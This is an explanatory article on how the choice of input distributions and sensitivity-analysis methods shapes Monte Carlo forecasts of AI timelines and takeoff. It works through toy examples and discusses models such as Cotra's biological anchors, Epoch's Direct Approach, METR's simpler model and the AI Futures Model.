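# How much the choice of input distributions drives Monte Carlo models of AI timelines and takeoff

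## What is a Monte Carlo forecast of AI progress, and what must its author choose?

A Monte Carlo forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how fast they will improve after that, by running a computer model many times with different inputs. The forecaster writes equations linking quantities such as spending on chips, the efficiency of software and the difficulty of the work that AI has to take over. Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so the forecaster gives a range for each one and says how likely the values within it are. A program draws one value from every range, calculates a date, then repeats the process with new draws. After thousands of repetitions, the dates form a distribution, and the forecaster reports its middle and spread.

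The mathematician Stanisław Ulam conceived the technique in the 1940s, and engineers and risk assessors now use it routinely. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* accepts it for risk assessment "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". That condition is hard to meet for AI. No machine has yet replaced a whole research staff, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate how long that will take, and they have to combine some measured trends with a good deal of judgment.

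### The models

The main published models appeared between 2020 and 2026:

- 2020: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report used the human brain as a yardstick for the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Its median date was 2050.
- 2023: Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model let AI automate a growing share of AI research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* is the public version.
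- 2023: Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, published the Direct Approach model, which derives the computation requirement from the way language models improve with scale.
- 2025: Epoch's GATE model added the wider economy and its feedback into AI progress.
- April 2025: Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, published the timelines model behind the scenario AI 2027, with contributions from the forecasting company FutureSearch.
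- 2025: Davidson and Tom Houlden, for the research group Forethought, modeled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software without additional chips.
- December 2025: AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the AI 2027 models. The group shortened its forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and revised them again in August and November 2026.
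- February 2026: Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, built a pared-down alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

### Measures and milestones

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. If a developer triples its training computation and improves its software so that the same result takes half as much computation, its effective compute grows sixfold.

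A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a person. METR gives AI systems tasks of known length and finds the length at which they succeed at a given rate. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes, on average, 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon grows superexponentially if each doubling takes less time, or less effective compute, than the one before.

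Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. In Kwa's model it follows directly from the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, people have half the work left and finish twice as fast, so the uplift is 2. If AI does a quarter of the tasks, the uplift is 1.33.

The models forecast different events, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Milestone | Meaning |
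|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | AI that does all the coding of a company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, in 30 times as many copies as the company has human research engineers, on 5% of its computation |
| Automated Coder (AC) | The point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs |
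| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can fully automate AI research, making human researchers unnecessary |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

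Takeoff is the period between an early automation milestone and AI far beyond human ability, for instance from AC to ASI. Takeoff speed refers to how long this period lasts. In several models, its length depends heavily on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

### How the simulation works

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology wrote the standard account of the procedure (JCGM 2008) for measurement laboratories, but the account applies to forecasting with little change. It divides the work into formulation, propagation and summarizing.

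In the formulation step, the author chooses the quantity to estimate, lists the inputs it depends on, and writes equations connecting them. The author then gives each input a probability distribution (its input distribution). Inputs that depend on one another need a joint distribution. In the propagation step, the computer draws a value for every input from these distributions, uses the equations to calculate an answer, stores it, and repeats. In the summary step, the author sorts the stored answers and reads off the median, which half of the runs fall below, and usually the 10th and 90th percentiles, which bound the 80% interval.

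JCGM points out that the problem is deterministic and that random sampling is a practical way to approximate a calculation that is usually too hard to do exactly. The draws therefore do not represent chance events in the world. An input distribution expresses a belief about one quantity, and that belief may rest on professional judgment as well as measurements. Two careful people can choose different distributions from the same evidence.

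### From an interval to a distribution

Most people can state a belief as a range, such as "I am 80% sure that it lies between 3 and 12 months", though few can describe it as a curve. AI forecasters commonly turn such a statement into a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that cannot be negative and for which an error by a factor of two is equally likely in either direction.

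Two numbers fix a lognormal: a center m and a spread s, both on the logarithmic scale. For an 80% interval from a to b,

m = (ln a + ln b) ÷ 2

s = (ln b − ln a) ÷ 2.563

The divisor is 2.563 because the middle 80% of a bell curve is that many standard deviations wide. The median of the quantity itself is the square root of a × b, the geometric mean of the two ends.

One input of this kind in the Direct Approach model is the largest share of world output that anyone would spend on one training run. Epoch AI gives this share an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. From that interval, the formulas give m = −1.96 and s = 1.82, which match Epoch's published specification. The median is about 0.14%.

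Choosing the two ends of an interval therefore also sets the median. Eli Lifland's interval for the time horizon that a Superhuman Coder needs runs from one month to 1,200 years of working time, which puts the median at 10 years. If Lifland had raised the upper end tenfold only to express more doubt about it, the median would have risen to about 32 years.

### A worked example

A toy model shows the whole procedure. Its numbers are pure invention. AI has a time horizon of 1 hour today, the horizon doubles at a steady pace, and the milestone arrives when it reaches some required length. The only equation is

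wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The required horizon has a median of 2,048 hours, about one working year, with an 80% interval of 128 to 32,768 hours. This is a median of 11 doublings from 1 hour, with an 80% interval of 7 to 15. The doubling time has a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 3 to 12 months. The program draws both inputs independently from lognormal distributions.

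Suppose the first run draws a required horizon of 8,192 hours and a doubling time of 4 months. Reaching that horizon takes 13 doublings, or 52 months. The next run draws 512 hours and 10 months, so it takes 9 doublings, or 90 months. With both inputs at their medians, 11 doublings of 6 months each take 66 months, or five and a half years.

Over a very large number of runs, 80% of the waits fall between about 28 and 139 months. The median wait is about 64 months, slightly under the 66 of the central case, because needing 7 doublings instead of 11 shortens the wait by a factor of 1.57, while needing 15 lengthens it by a factor of only 1.36. In larger models, too, the median output can differ from the output at the median inputs, and forecasters publish both kinds of figure.

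### Sampling noise and input uncertainty

Because the draws are random, two batches of runs give slightly different medians. This sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. In the toy model, the median of 100 runs typically misses the true value by about 5 months, and the median of 10,000 runs misses it by about half a month. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model from Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, using 5,000 runs to test each change. He warned that the resulting shifts in the median are not precise to within a month or two.

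More runs do not narrow the 80% interval of 28 to 139 months. The interval reflects the author's uncertainty about the required horizon and the doubling time, and running the model adds no information about either. JCGM makes the general point that once the formulation is complete, mathematics fully determines the output distribution. Further runs only estimate that distribution more exactly. If the author had set the median doubling time at 4 months, the central case would have been 44 months instead of 66, and no number of runs would help determine which version is right.

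It helps to change an input or an assumption deliberately and measure how far the output moves. This is called sensitivity analysis. There are several ways to do it, and they do not always rank the inputs in the same order.

### What the author chooses

The author must first choose a milestone, and its wording can change the forecast enormously. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The author must also choose a measurable quantity that leads to the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came to prefer coding uplift to time horizon, partly because it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

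Then come the equations. Which quantities a model contains, and how they connect, are its structural assumptions. In the Direct Approach model, investment, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency all follow extrapolated trends. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which their product exceeds the requirement. AI never speeds up its own development in this model. In METR's model it does, through two equations:

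growth of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = logistic(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here S is software efficiency, L human labor, C computation, and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining share, 1 − f, so as f rises, their labor achieves more and software improves faster. This raises effective compute (C × S), which raises f again. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computation contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which half the tasks are automatable, and v sets how quickly automation increases with capability. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so Kwa forecast 99% automation instead of full automation, with a median date of 2032.

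Kwa's model has 8 parameters and the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa left out research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments), which strongly affects takeoff in the larger model, and superexponential growth in time horizons. Input ranges cannot capture uncertainty about such omissions, because the omitted quantities have no inputs.

After choosing the equations, the author must give every input a central value and a width. Some of these come from data. Epoch AI took several others from a poll of its own staff, Kwa describes the assumptions behind the simpler model as basically educated guesses, and AI Futures Project states that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis. Two people using the same model can therefore choose very different inputs. Lifland's median for the time horizon that a Superhuman Coder needs was 10 working years, while Nikola Jurkovic's was a month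 and a half. That gap is a little over six doublings, which would take more than two years of steady exponential growth at the 4.5-month doubling time that both accepted.

The author also picks a family of distributions. Kwa used triangular ones, which rise in a straight line to a peak, fall in a straight line, and give no probability to values outside their limits. A lognormal gives some probability to values far above its interval. The author must also choose whether to correlate the parameters. Kwa drew them independently, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic made some of the obstacles in their model hard or easy together.

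An author who is unsure which equation holds can assign a weight to each candidate. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth in time horizons, 45% to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. The simulation then uses each curve in a share of runs equal to its weight. These weights, like the input distributions, are priors if the author sets them before checking the model against new data. The weights bring some structural uncertainty into the simulation, but only among the curves the author included.

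The author must also choose how to report runs that never reach the milestone. In the Direct Approach model, transformative AI arrives by 2030 in 57% of runs and by 2100 in 91%. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled its charts as though arrival within the century were certain, which hid the remaining runs.

Many forecasters then adjust the model's result by judgment to reach an all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it does not represent. An author can also use new evidence to adjust the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept the existing input distributions but discarded every simulated future that did not match a new estimate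 that AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had put the probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

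## How can one measure which inputs matter most?

Sensitivity analysis can show a forecaster which input to study next and which inputs can safely be fixed at a single value. Modelers often confuse it with uncertainty analysis, which measures only how widely the results spread. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from a search for sensitivity analysis and found that 24 didn't contain a sensitivity analysis.

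### Changing one input at a time

A common test is to set every input to its central value, move one of them to the low and high ends of its range, and record the output each time. In the toy model of the previous section, the central case is 11 doublings of 6 months each, or 5.5 years. Varying only the required horizon, from 7 to 15 doublings, gives waits of 3.5 to 7.5 years. Varying only the doubling time, from 3 to 12 months, gives waits of 2.75 to 11 years. By this test, the doubling time matters about twice as much as the required horizon.

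The result is easy to interpret because only one input changes. But the test leaves out cases where two inputs are unusual at once. If AI needs 15 doublings and each takes 12 months, the wait is 15 years. Adding the two separate effects to the central case gives 13. The other two years come from an interaction, because slower doublings add more time when more of them remain. The omission matters fairly little here, since only 1% of runs have both inputs above their 80% intervals.

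Tests that vary one input at a time miss a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) proved this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. They treated each input's range as one side of a cube, with the central case in the middle. One-at-a-time tests reach only points inside the sphere that just touches the cube's faces. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half the cube. With ten, it fills 0.25%, so the tests miss more than 99.75% of the combinations. For the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model, the same formula gives about two parts in ten million billion.

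A ranking can be right even if the test leaves much of the input space unexplored. In a linear model, each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, and Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time tests there. But only 7% of the papers in their review had a clearly linear model, and AI forecasts multiply growth rates and often contain feedback loops. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only at a particular combination of inputs, which a modeler would miss by always returning to the central case before changing the next input.

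Keeping inputs near their central values has practical advantages. Models crash or produce bad results more often when many inputs change at once. Epoch AI warns that optimization errors make GATE's predictions unreliable for some parameter values. For the Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI drew 10,000 samples of the parameter values, but it calls the sensitivity analysis behind its separate parameter ranking "superficial".

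Kwa used a better test that is still easy to run. In METR's simpler model, Kwa held one input at a series of values, drew all the others from their distributions, and plotted the median date of 99% automation. Faster-diminishing returns to software research (β) and slower automation delayed that date most. The split of research between labor and computation had little effect, because both grow quickly.

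These plots can still miss the effects of combining inputs. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. Yet by Kwa's figures, automation slowness above 3.6 is enough alone to push the median past 2036, and Kwa's range for this input runs from 1.5 to 4.2. At 3.6, AI has to become 37 times as efficient to go from automating 50% of the work to 73%. Settling the question would require a plot that varies both inputs.

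### Dividing up the variance

Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, describes a method that moves all the inputs together and then assigns each a share of the output's variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The share for input X_i is its first-order index:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the output, such as the wait in months. To calculate the numerator, one holds X_i at one value, lets every other input vary, and averages the resulting waits, then repeats this for many other values of X_i. The numerator is the variance of these averages, so if they differ widely, X_i matters a good deal. An index of 0.7 means that learning the true value of X_i would remove, on average, 70% of the variance in Y.

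The first-order indices add up to 1 only if the inputs don't interact. Sobol′ warns against ranking inputs by these indices when their sum is much less than 1. In one of Sobol′'s examples, two chemical elements matter mainly through the compounds they form together, so each could have a small index while the pair has a large one. In a numerical example, Sobol′ multiplies eight factors, two of them important. Those two each have a first-order index of 0.329, their interaction has an index of 0.110, and the eight first-order indices sum to about 0.78.

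An input's total-effect index is its first-order index, the share of the output's variance it explains alone, plus the share from all its interactions with other inputs. It equals the share of variance that would remain, on average, if all the other inputs were known. An input can safely be fixed if its total-effect index is near zero, but a low first-order index is not enough because it leaves out interactions.

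Sobol′ also showed how to estimate both indices from model runs alone. To estimate the total effect of X_i, one runs the model on a random draw of all the inputs, then runs it again with only X_i redrawn. The index is half the average squared difference between the two outputs, taken across many such pairs, divided by the total variance. For the first-order index, one instead keeps X_i, redraws every other input, and measures how closely the two outputs agree.

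In the toy model, with the wait measured in months, the first-order index is 76% for the doubling time and 18% for the required horizon. The remaining 6% comes from their interaction, so the total-effect indices are 82% and 24%. The wait is the product of the doubling time and the number of doublings, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum and removes the interaction. The variance is 0.293 for the logarithm of the doubling time and about 0.081 for the logarithm of the number of doublings, approximating the latter by the square of the number's relative spread. The doubling time therefore accounts for about 78% of the variance in the logarithm of the wait.

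The method assumes that the inputs are independent. If a modeler makes several of them tend to be high or low together, the variance can't be cleanly split into a share for each. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the obstacles in one of their models a correlation of 0.7. A forecaster can treat the correlated inputs as a single input, for which Sobol′ defines the same two indices.

### How the author's ranges affect the ranking

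Suppose that new evidence narrows the toy model's 80% interval for the doubling time from 3–12 months to 4.5–8 months. The median is still 6 months and the central case is still 5.5 years, but the log variance of the doubling time drops from 0.293 to 0.050, and its share of the total falls from about 78% to about 38%. The required horizon's share rises to about 62%, although its own distribution is unchanged. The one-at-a-time ranking also reverses. Varying the doubling time across its new interval moves the wait only between 4.1 and 7.3 years, a smaller change than the required horizon produces.

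An input's measured importance therefore depends on the range the modeler gave it. Saltelli and colleagues consider this a merit, because a quantity that nobody doubts adds no uncertainty to a forecast. Changing every input by the same percentage would avoid this dependence, but the results would be less useful because they would not reflect how uncertain each input is. In the toy model, a 10% longer doubling time adds 6.6 months to the wait and a 10% longer required horizon adds only 0.8 months, even though the required horizon is uncertain by a factor of 256 and the doubling time by a factor of 4.

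An input's measured importance depends on the range it is given, which is a problem when the ranges are guesses. A forecaster who is overconfident about an input will give it too narrow a range and underestimate its importance, and an input with no range gets an importance of zero. Lifland and Jurkovic entered the current 80% time horizon as a single figure, 15 minutes, so no analysis of their input ranges could detect its influence. They also initially fixed the share of AI progress that comes from software at 50%. When Lifland gave that share a range in May 2025, the median date for a Superhuman Coder shifted later by three months in one version of the model and by two months in the other.

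Modelers can also distort input ranges on purpose. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether a modeler has inflated or deflated the uncertainties, citing the econometrician Edward Leamer's concern that an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide result, which tempts modelers to "massage" the ranges until the output looks better. For AI forecasts, this means asking where each interval came from before trusting a ranking based on it.

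### Replacing one forecaster's inputs with another's

One can measure the effect of inputs by running the same model with the inputs of forecasters who disagree. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps model, which adds up the time needed to overcome a list of obstacles, gave a median Superhuman Coder date of 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's, and 2032 with those of FutureSearch's forecasters. This five-year range reflects disagreement between people who had studied the question, so it does not depend on how wide an interval each of them chose.

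The test covers only disagreements that can be entered as inputs to the model, and only among the people who took part. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* points out that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Replacing a whole set of inputs also doesn't show which one moved the date. For example, FutureSearch's median for the time-horizon obstacle was shorter than Lifland's (12.7 months of progress against 18), but its median for working without outside feedback was about three times as long (18.3 months against 6).

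Replacing the inputs one by one helps, but the order affects how much of the difference each input accounts for. Suppose a second forecaster uses the toy model with a doubling time of 4 months and a requirement of 14 doublings. The central wait is then 56 months, down from the first forecaster's 66. If the first forecaster adopts the new doubling time first, the wait drops to 44 months, and the new requirement then adds 12. If the requirement changes first, it adds 18. The 10-month difference is therefore the net result of two larger disagreements that partly cancel, and neither has a unique size.

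The same difficulty arises when a modeler lists the effects of several revisions. In May 2025, Lifland measured how seven changes affected the median of each version of the model. For the time-horizon version, the effects sum to 21 months, but the median moved 18 months. For the benchmarks-and-gaps version, they sum to 13 months, but the median moved 15. Lifland attributes the mismatch to sampling noise, though interactions between the changes could cause one even with unlimited runs.

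### Switching a structural assumption on and off

These methods can test an equation only if somebody writes an alternative to it. In a structural test, the modeler replaces or removes part of the model, keeps the inputs the same, and compares the results. In *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped create the AI Futures Model, replaced superexponential growth in time horizons with a plain exponential. This delayed the model's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the more recent doubling time of about four months, the date moved to 2030, removing most of the delay.

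Kokotajlo doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed in such a test. Someone who switches to an exponential is also interpreting time horizons differently, and may then want a different requirement for the Automated Coder. The test measures the effect of changing only the equation, which may leave a combination of inputs that no forecaster believes.

Sometimes a single input controls part of a model's structure. In the AI Futures Model, one input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If every doubling is equally hard, the time horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. Kwa found that changing this input could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A Monte Carlo simulation can sample such an input like any other, and a variance-based index will then include this part of the structural uncertainty.

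Two models' forecasts can differ because of their input values, their equations, or both. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the AI 2027 time-horizon model put the arrival of the Superhuman Coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* attributes about one of the five years to new parameter values and another to slower projected growth in computation and staff. The other three came mainly from changes to the equations, which reduced the speedup from early automation and accounted for the computation used in experiments. On this accounting, changing only the inputs would have produced less than half of the shift.

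### Runs that never reach the milestone

Many simulated runs never reach the milestone, or reach it only after the simulation ends, so they have no date to average. If a forecaster treats the wait in these runs as infinite, the mean is also infinite and the variance is undefined. Sobol′'s method requires a finite variance, so it cannot be applied directly to the date.

If the author records the unfinished runs as ending at some final date, each input's share of the variance depends on the date chosen. Suppose 10% of runs in the toy model stall forever, whatever the other inputs are. Whether progress stalls then accounts for about half the variance if the author records those runs as 20-year waits, and 98% if they are recorded as 100-year waits. The median wait is about 70 months either way, up from 64 without stalls.

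Medians and other percentiles are therefore safer, as long as they fall within the simulated period. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported the 90th percentile of the benchmarks-and-gaps model only as later than 2050 for both Lifland's inputs and FutureSearch's, so the two percentiles could differ by decades and the results would not show it.

Another solution is to measure the probability of arrival before a stated date. Every run then counts as a yes or a no, the variance is always finite, and Sobol′'s indices work again. The stated date affects the ranking, however, as the toy model shows (here without stalls):

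| Input held fixed | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 3 months | over 99% | over 99% |
| Doubling time of 12 months | 3% | 90% |
| Requirement of 7 doublings | 75% | over 99% |
| Requirement of 15 doublings | 23% | 90% |

The doubling time matters far more than the other input over five years, but the two have nearly the same effect over 15 years. Someone planning for the next few years could therefore reasonably want to study different inputs from someone planning for the 2040s.

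Saltelli and colleagues also describe moment-independent methods, which measure how far an input changes the whole distribution of results instead of its variance. These methods can treat "never" as one more outcome. A simpler method, Monte Carlo filtering, sorts finished simulations by their results and compares the inputs behind them. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* reports one such comparison. In 17% of all runs, improvements in AI's research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's uplift to AI research take less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. The same was true of 35% of the runs that reached a Superhuman Coder in 2027. Part of this difference arises because the modelers specified that coding and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together.

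## How much does the assumed compute requirement decide the date in compute-based models?

Four of the models treat compute as the main limit on AI progress. Their authors estimate the effective compute needed to train a sufficiently capable system, project how fast the largest training runs will grow, and find the year when those runs will be large enough. The requirement is the hardest part to estimate, and candidate values in the oldest model span thirteen orders of magnitude. But the assumed growth rate can move the date just as far, and later data has corrected that assumption more clearly than it has the requirement.

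### A requirement based on the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra defined six possible comparisons, called anchors, such as the computation in a child's brain as it grows up or in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. Each anchor got a weight, the probability that it was the right guide. The table shows these weights, with the median compute requirements from Epoch AI's summary of the report, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

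| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like computing power, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
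| Long-horizon neural network | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is 10^16, ten times the report's estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much subjective time must pass before it is clear whether a change to the model helped. H is a property of the training problem, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures what a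 finished system can do.

The compute requirement rises in direct proportion to the horizon length, H, and Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model can learn to write grammatical English from feedback on each word. If it must also learn to master new skills over several months, each training example might have to last months of subjective time. Cotra called the horizon length the report's biggest source of uncertainty.

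Cotra then cut off the low end of each distribution. DeepMind had already used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, without transforming the economy. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below that level and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and Cotra accounted for this when setting the weights.

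The weights are judgments, and Cotra writes that they depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". Cotra gave an 80% probability that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would suffice, but could see how someone else might say one third. If that person still accepted Cotra's 90% probability that the evolution anchor's compute or less would suffice, the median requirement would move up to the evolution anchor.

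With Cotra's own weights, the extreme anchors have little effect on the median. If we order the anchors from least to most compute and ignore their overlap, the first three hold 35% of the probability and the medium-horizon anchor holds the next 30%, so the halfway point falls exactly in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. Reviewing the report's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. The other anchors mainly determine how much probability goes to very early and very late dates.

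To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra projected three trends. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Cotra also assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if it requires more computation than evolution used. The model gives an 8% probability of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

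### Converting orders of magnitude into years

Suppose that the effective compute of the largest training run is C₀ today and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years it is C₀ × 10^(g × t). It reaches a requirement R after

T = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C₀) ÷ g

years. Raising R by k orders of magnitude adds k to the numerator, so it delays arrival by k/g years.

At g = 0.5, effective compute roughly triples each year, and each extra order of magnitude of required compute delays the date by two years. At g = 1, effective compute grows tenfold each year, and the delay is one year. The 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution medians therefore move the date by 26 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. For the person who says one third instead of 80%, the median requirement rises by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which delays the date by 13 years at the slower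 rate and 6.5 at the faster one.

The growth rate has a large effect on the date because it determines how long the whole increase in compute takes, not just the part in dispute. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor's median is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. At g = 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, that increase takes 23 years, and AI would arrive in about 2043. At g = 1, it takes 11.5 years, and AI would arrive in 2031 or 2032. To get the earlier date with the slower growth, one would have to lower the requirement by a factor of more than 500,000, to about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is close to the lifetime anchor.

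The k/g rule fails if growth slows down, since later orders of magnitude then take longer to cross than earlier ones. The general formula adds up the time for each small step:

delay = ∫ dx ÷ g(x), from x = log₁₀ R to x = log₁₀ R + k

Here g(x) is the growth rate when effective compute reaches 10^x. Suppose compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until it reaches 10^33, and by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year after that. Raising the requirement from 10^32 to 10^34 then delays the date by five years, one for the first order of magnitude and four for the second. The rule with g = 1 would give a delay of two years. If growth stops before compute reaches the requirement, the delay is infinite.

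Cotra's trends slow down in this way. Once spending reaches 1% of GDP, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and improvements in hardware and algorithms have limits too. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) lists the dates that Cotra's method gives for three compute requirements: 2043 for about 10^33 FLOP, 2050 for 10^36 and 2062 for 10^39. The first three extra orders of magnitude add 7 years and the next three add 12, so average growth falls from 0.43 orders of magnitude a year to 0.25.

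### A requirement based on scaling laws

In the Direct Approach model, Epoch AI derived the requirement from measurements of language models. A scaling law describes how a model's errors shrink as it grows and trains on more text. Epoch used one that DeepMind fitted in 2022 to more than 400 models and tested by training a new one, Chinchilla:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. L − E therefore measures how far the model's text is from human text.

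Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (May 2024) explains the next steps as a game in which a judge reads a text and decides whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. An ideal judge gains an average of L − E units of evidence per token and needs about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 9) to go from even odds to 90% confidence. If L − E is 0.22, the judge needs 10 tokens. Human judges need more, so Epoch multiplies the number of tokens by a slowdown factor. When the result exceeds the length of a typical scientific paper, Epoch treats the AI as able to do science as well as a scientist. It regards the compute needed for this as an upper bound, since an AI might transform science without being able to imitate scientists.

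As a rough example, if a paper has 10,000 tokens and a human judge needs 50 times as much text as an ideal one, the ideal judge must need 200 tokens, so L − E must fall to 0.011. Chinchilla's value is about 0.25 by DeepMind's constants. If the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, L − E shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β). With DeepMind's exponents of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that power is −0.154, so a tenfold reduction in L − E takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The example therefore requires about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly nine orders of magnitude more than Chinchilla used.

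Because the curve is so steep, a tenfold error in either of the two inputs that describe the game, the slowdown factor and the length of text the AI has to sustain, makes the compute requirement wrong by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch had no measurement of the slowdown factor, though its report describes an experiment that could provide one.

Convergence Analysis varied both inputs in Epoch's interactive model. By default, the model uses an 80% interval of 6.6 to 433 for the slowdown factor and gives a median date of 2033. The second column below is calculated from DeepMind's exponents and the medians of the intervals.

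| Change | Rise in median requirement | Median date | Delay per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2.5 orders | 2039 | 2.4 years |
| Text ten times as long | 6.5 orders | 2057 | 3.7 years |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 8.0 orders | 2076 | 5.4 years |

The delay per order of magnitude more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, as expected if growth slows. The comparison is approximate because some of the changes also narrow the interval, and because Epoch adjusts the distribution to account for no training run having yet produced transformative AI. That adjustment also limits how much earlier the median can move. The earliest median that Convergence Analysis could obtain was 2025.

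Even the scaling law, the part of the model with the most data behind it, is uncertain. In April 2024, Epoch reported that DeepMind's equation did not fit DeepMind's own results, which Epoch had reconstructed from a published graph. Epoch's new fit raises β from 0.28 to 0.37, so a tenfold reduction in L − E takes 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 6.5. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into Epoch's Python version of the model, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

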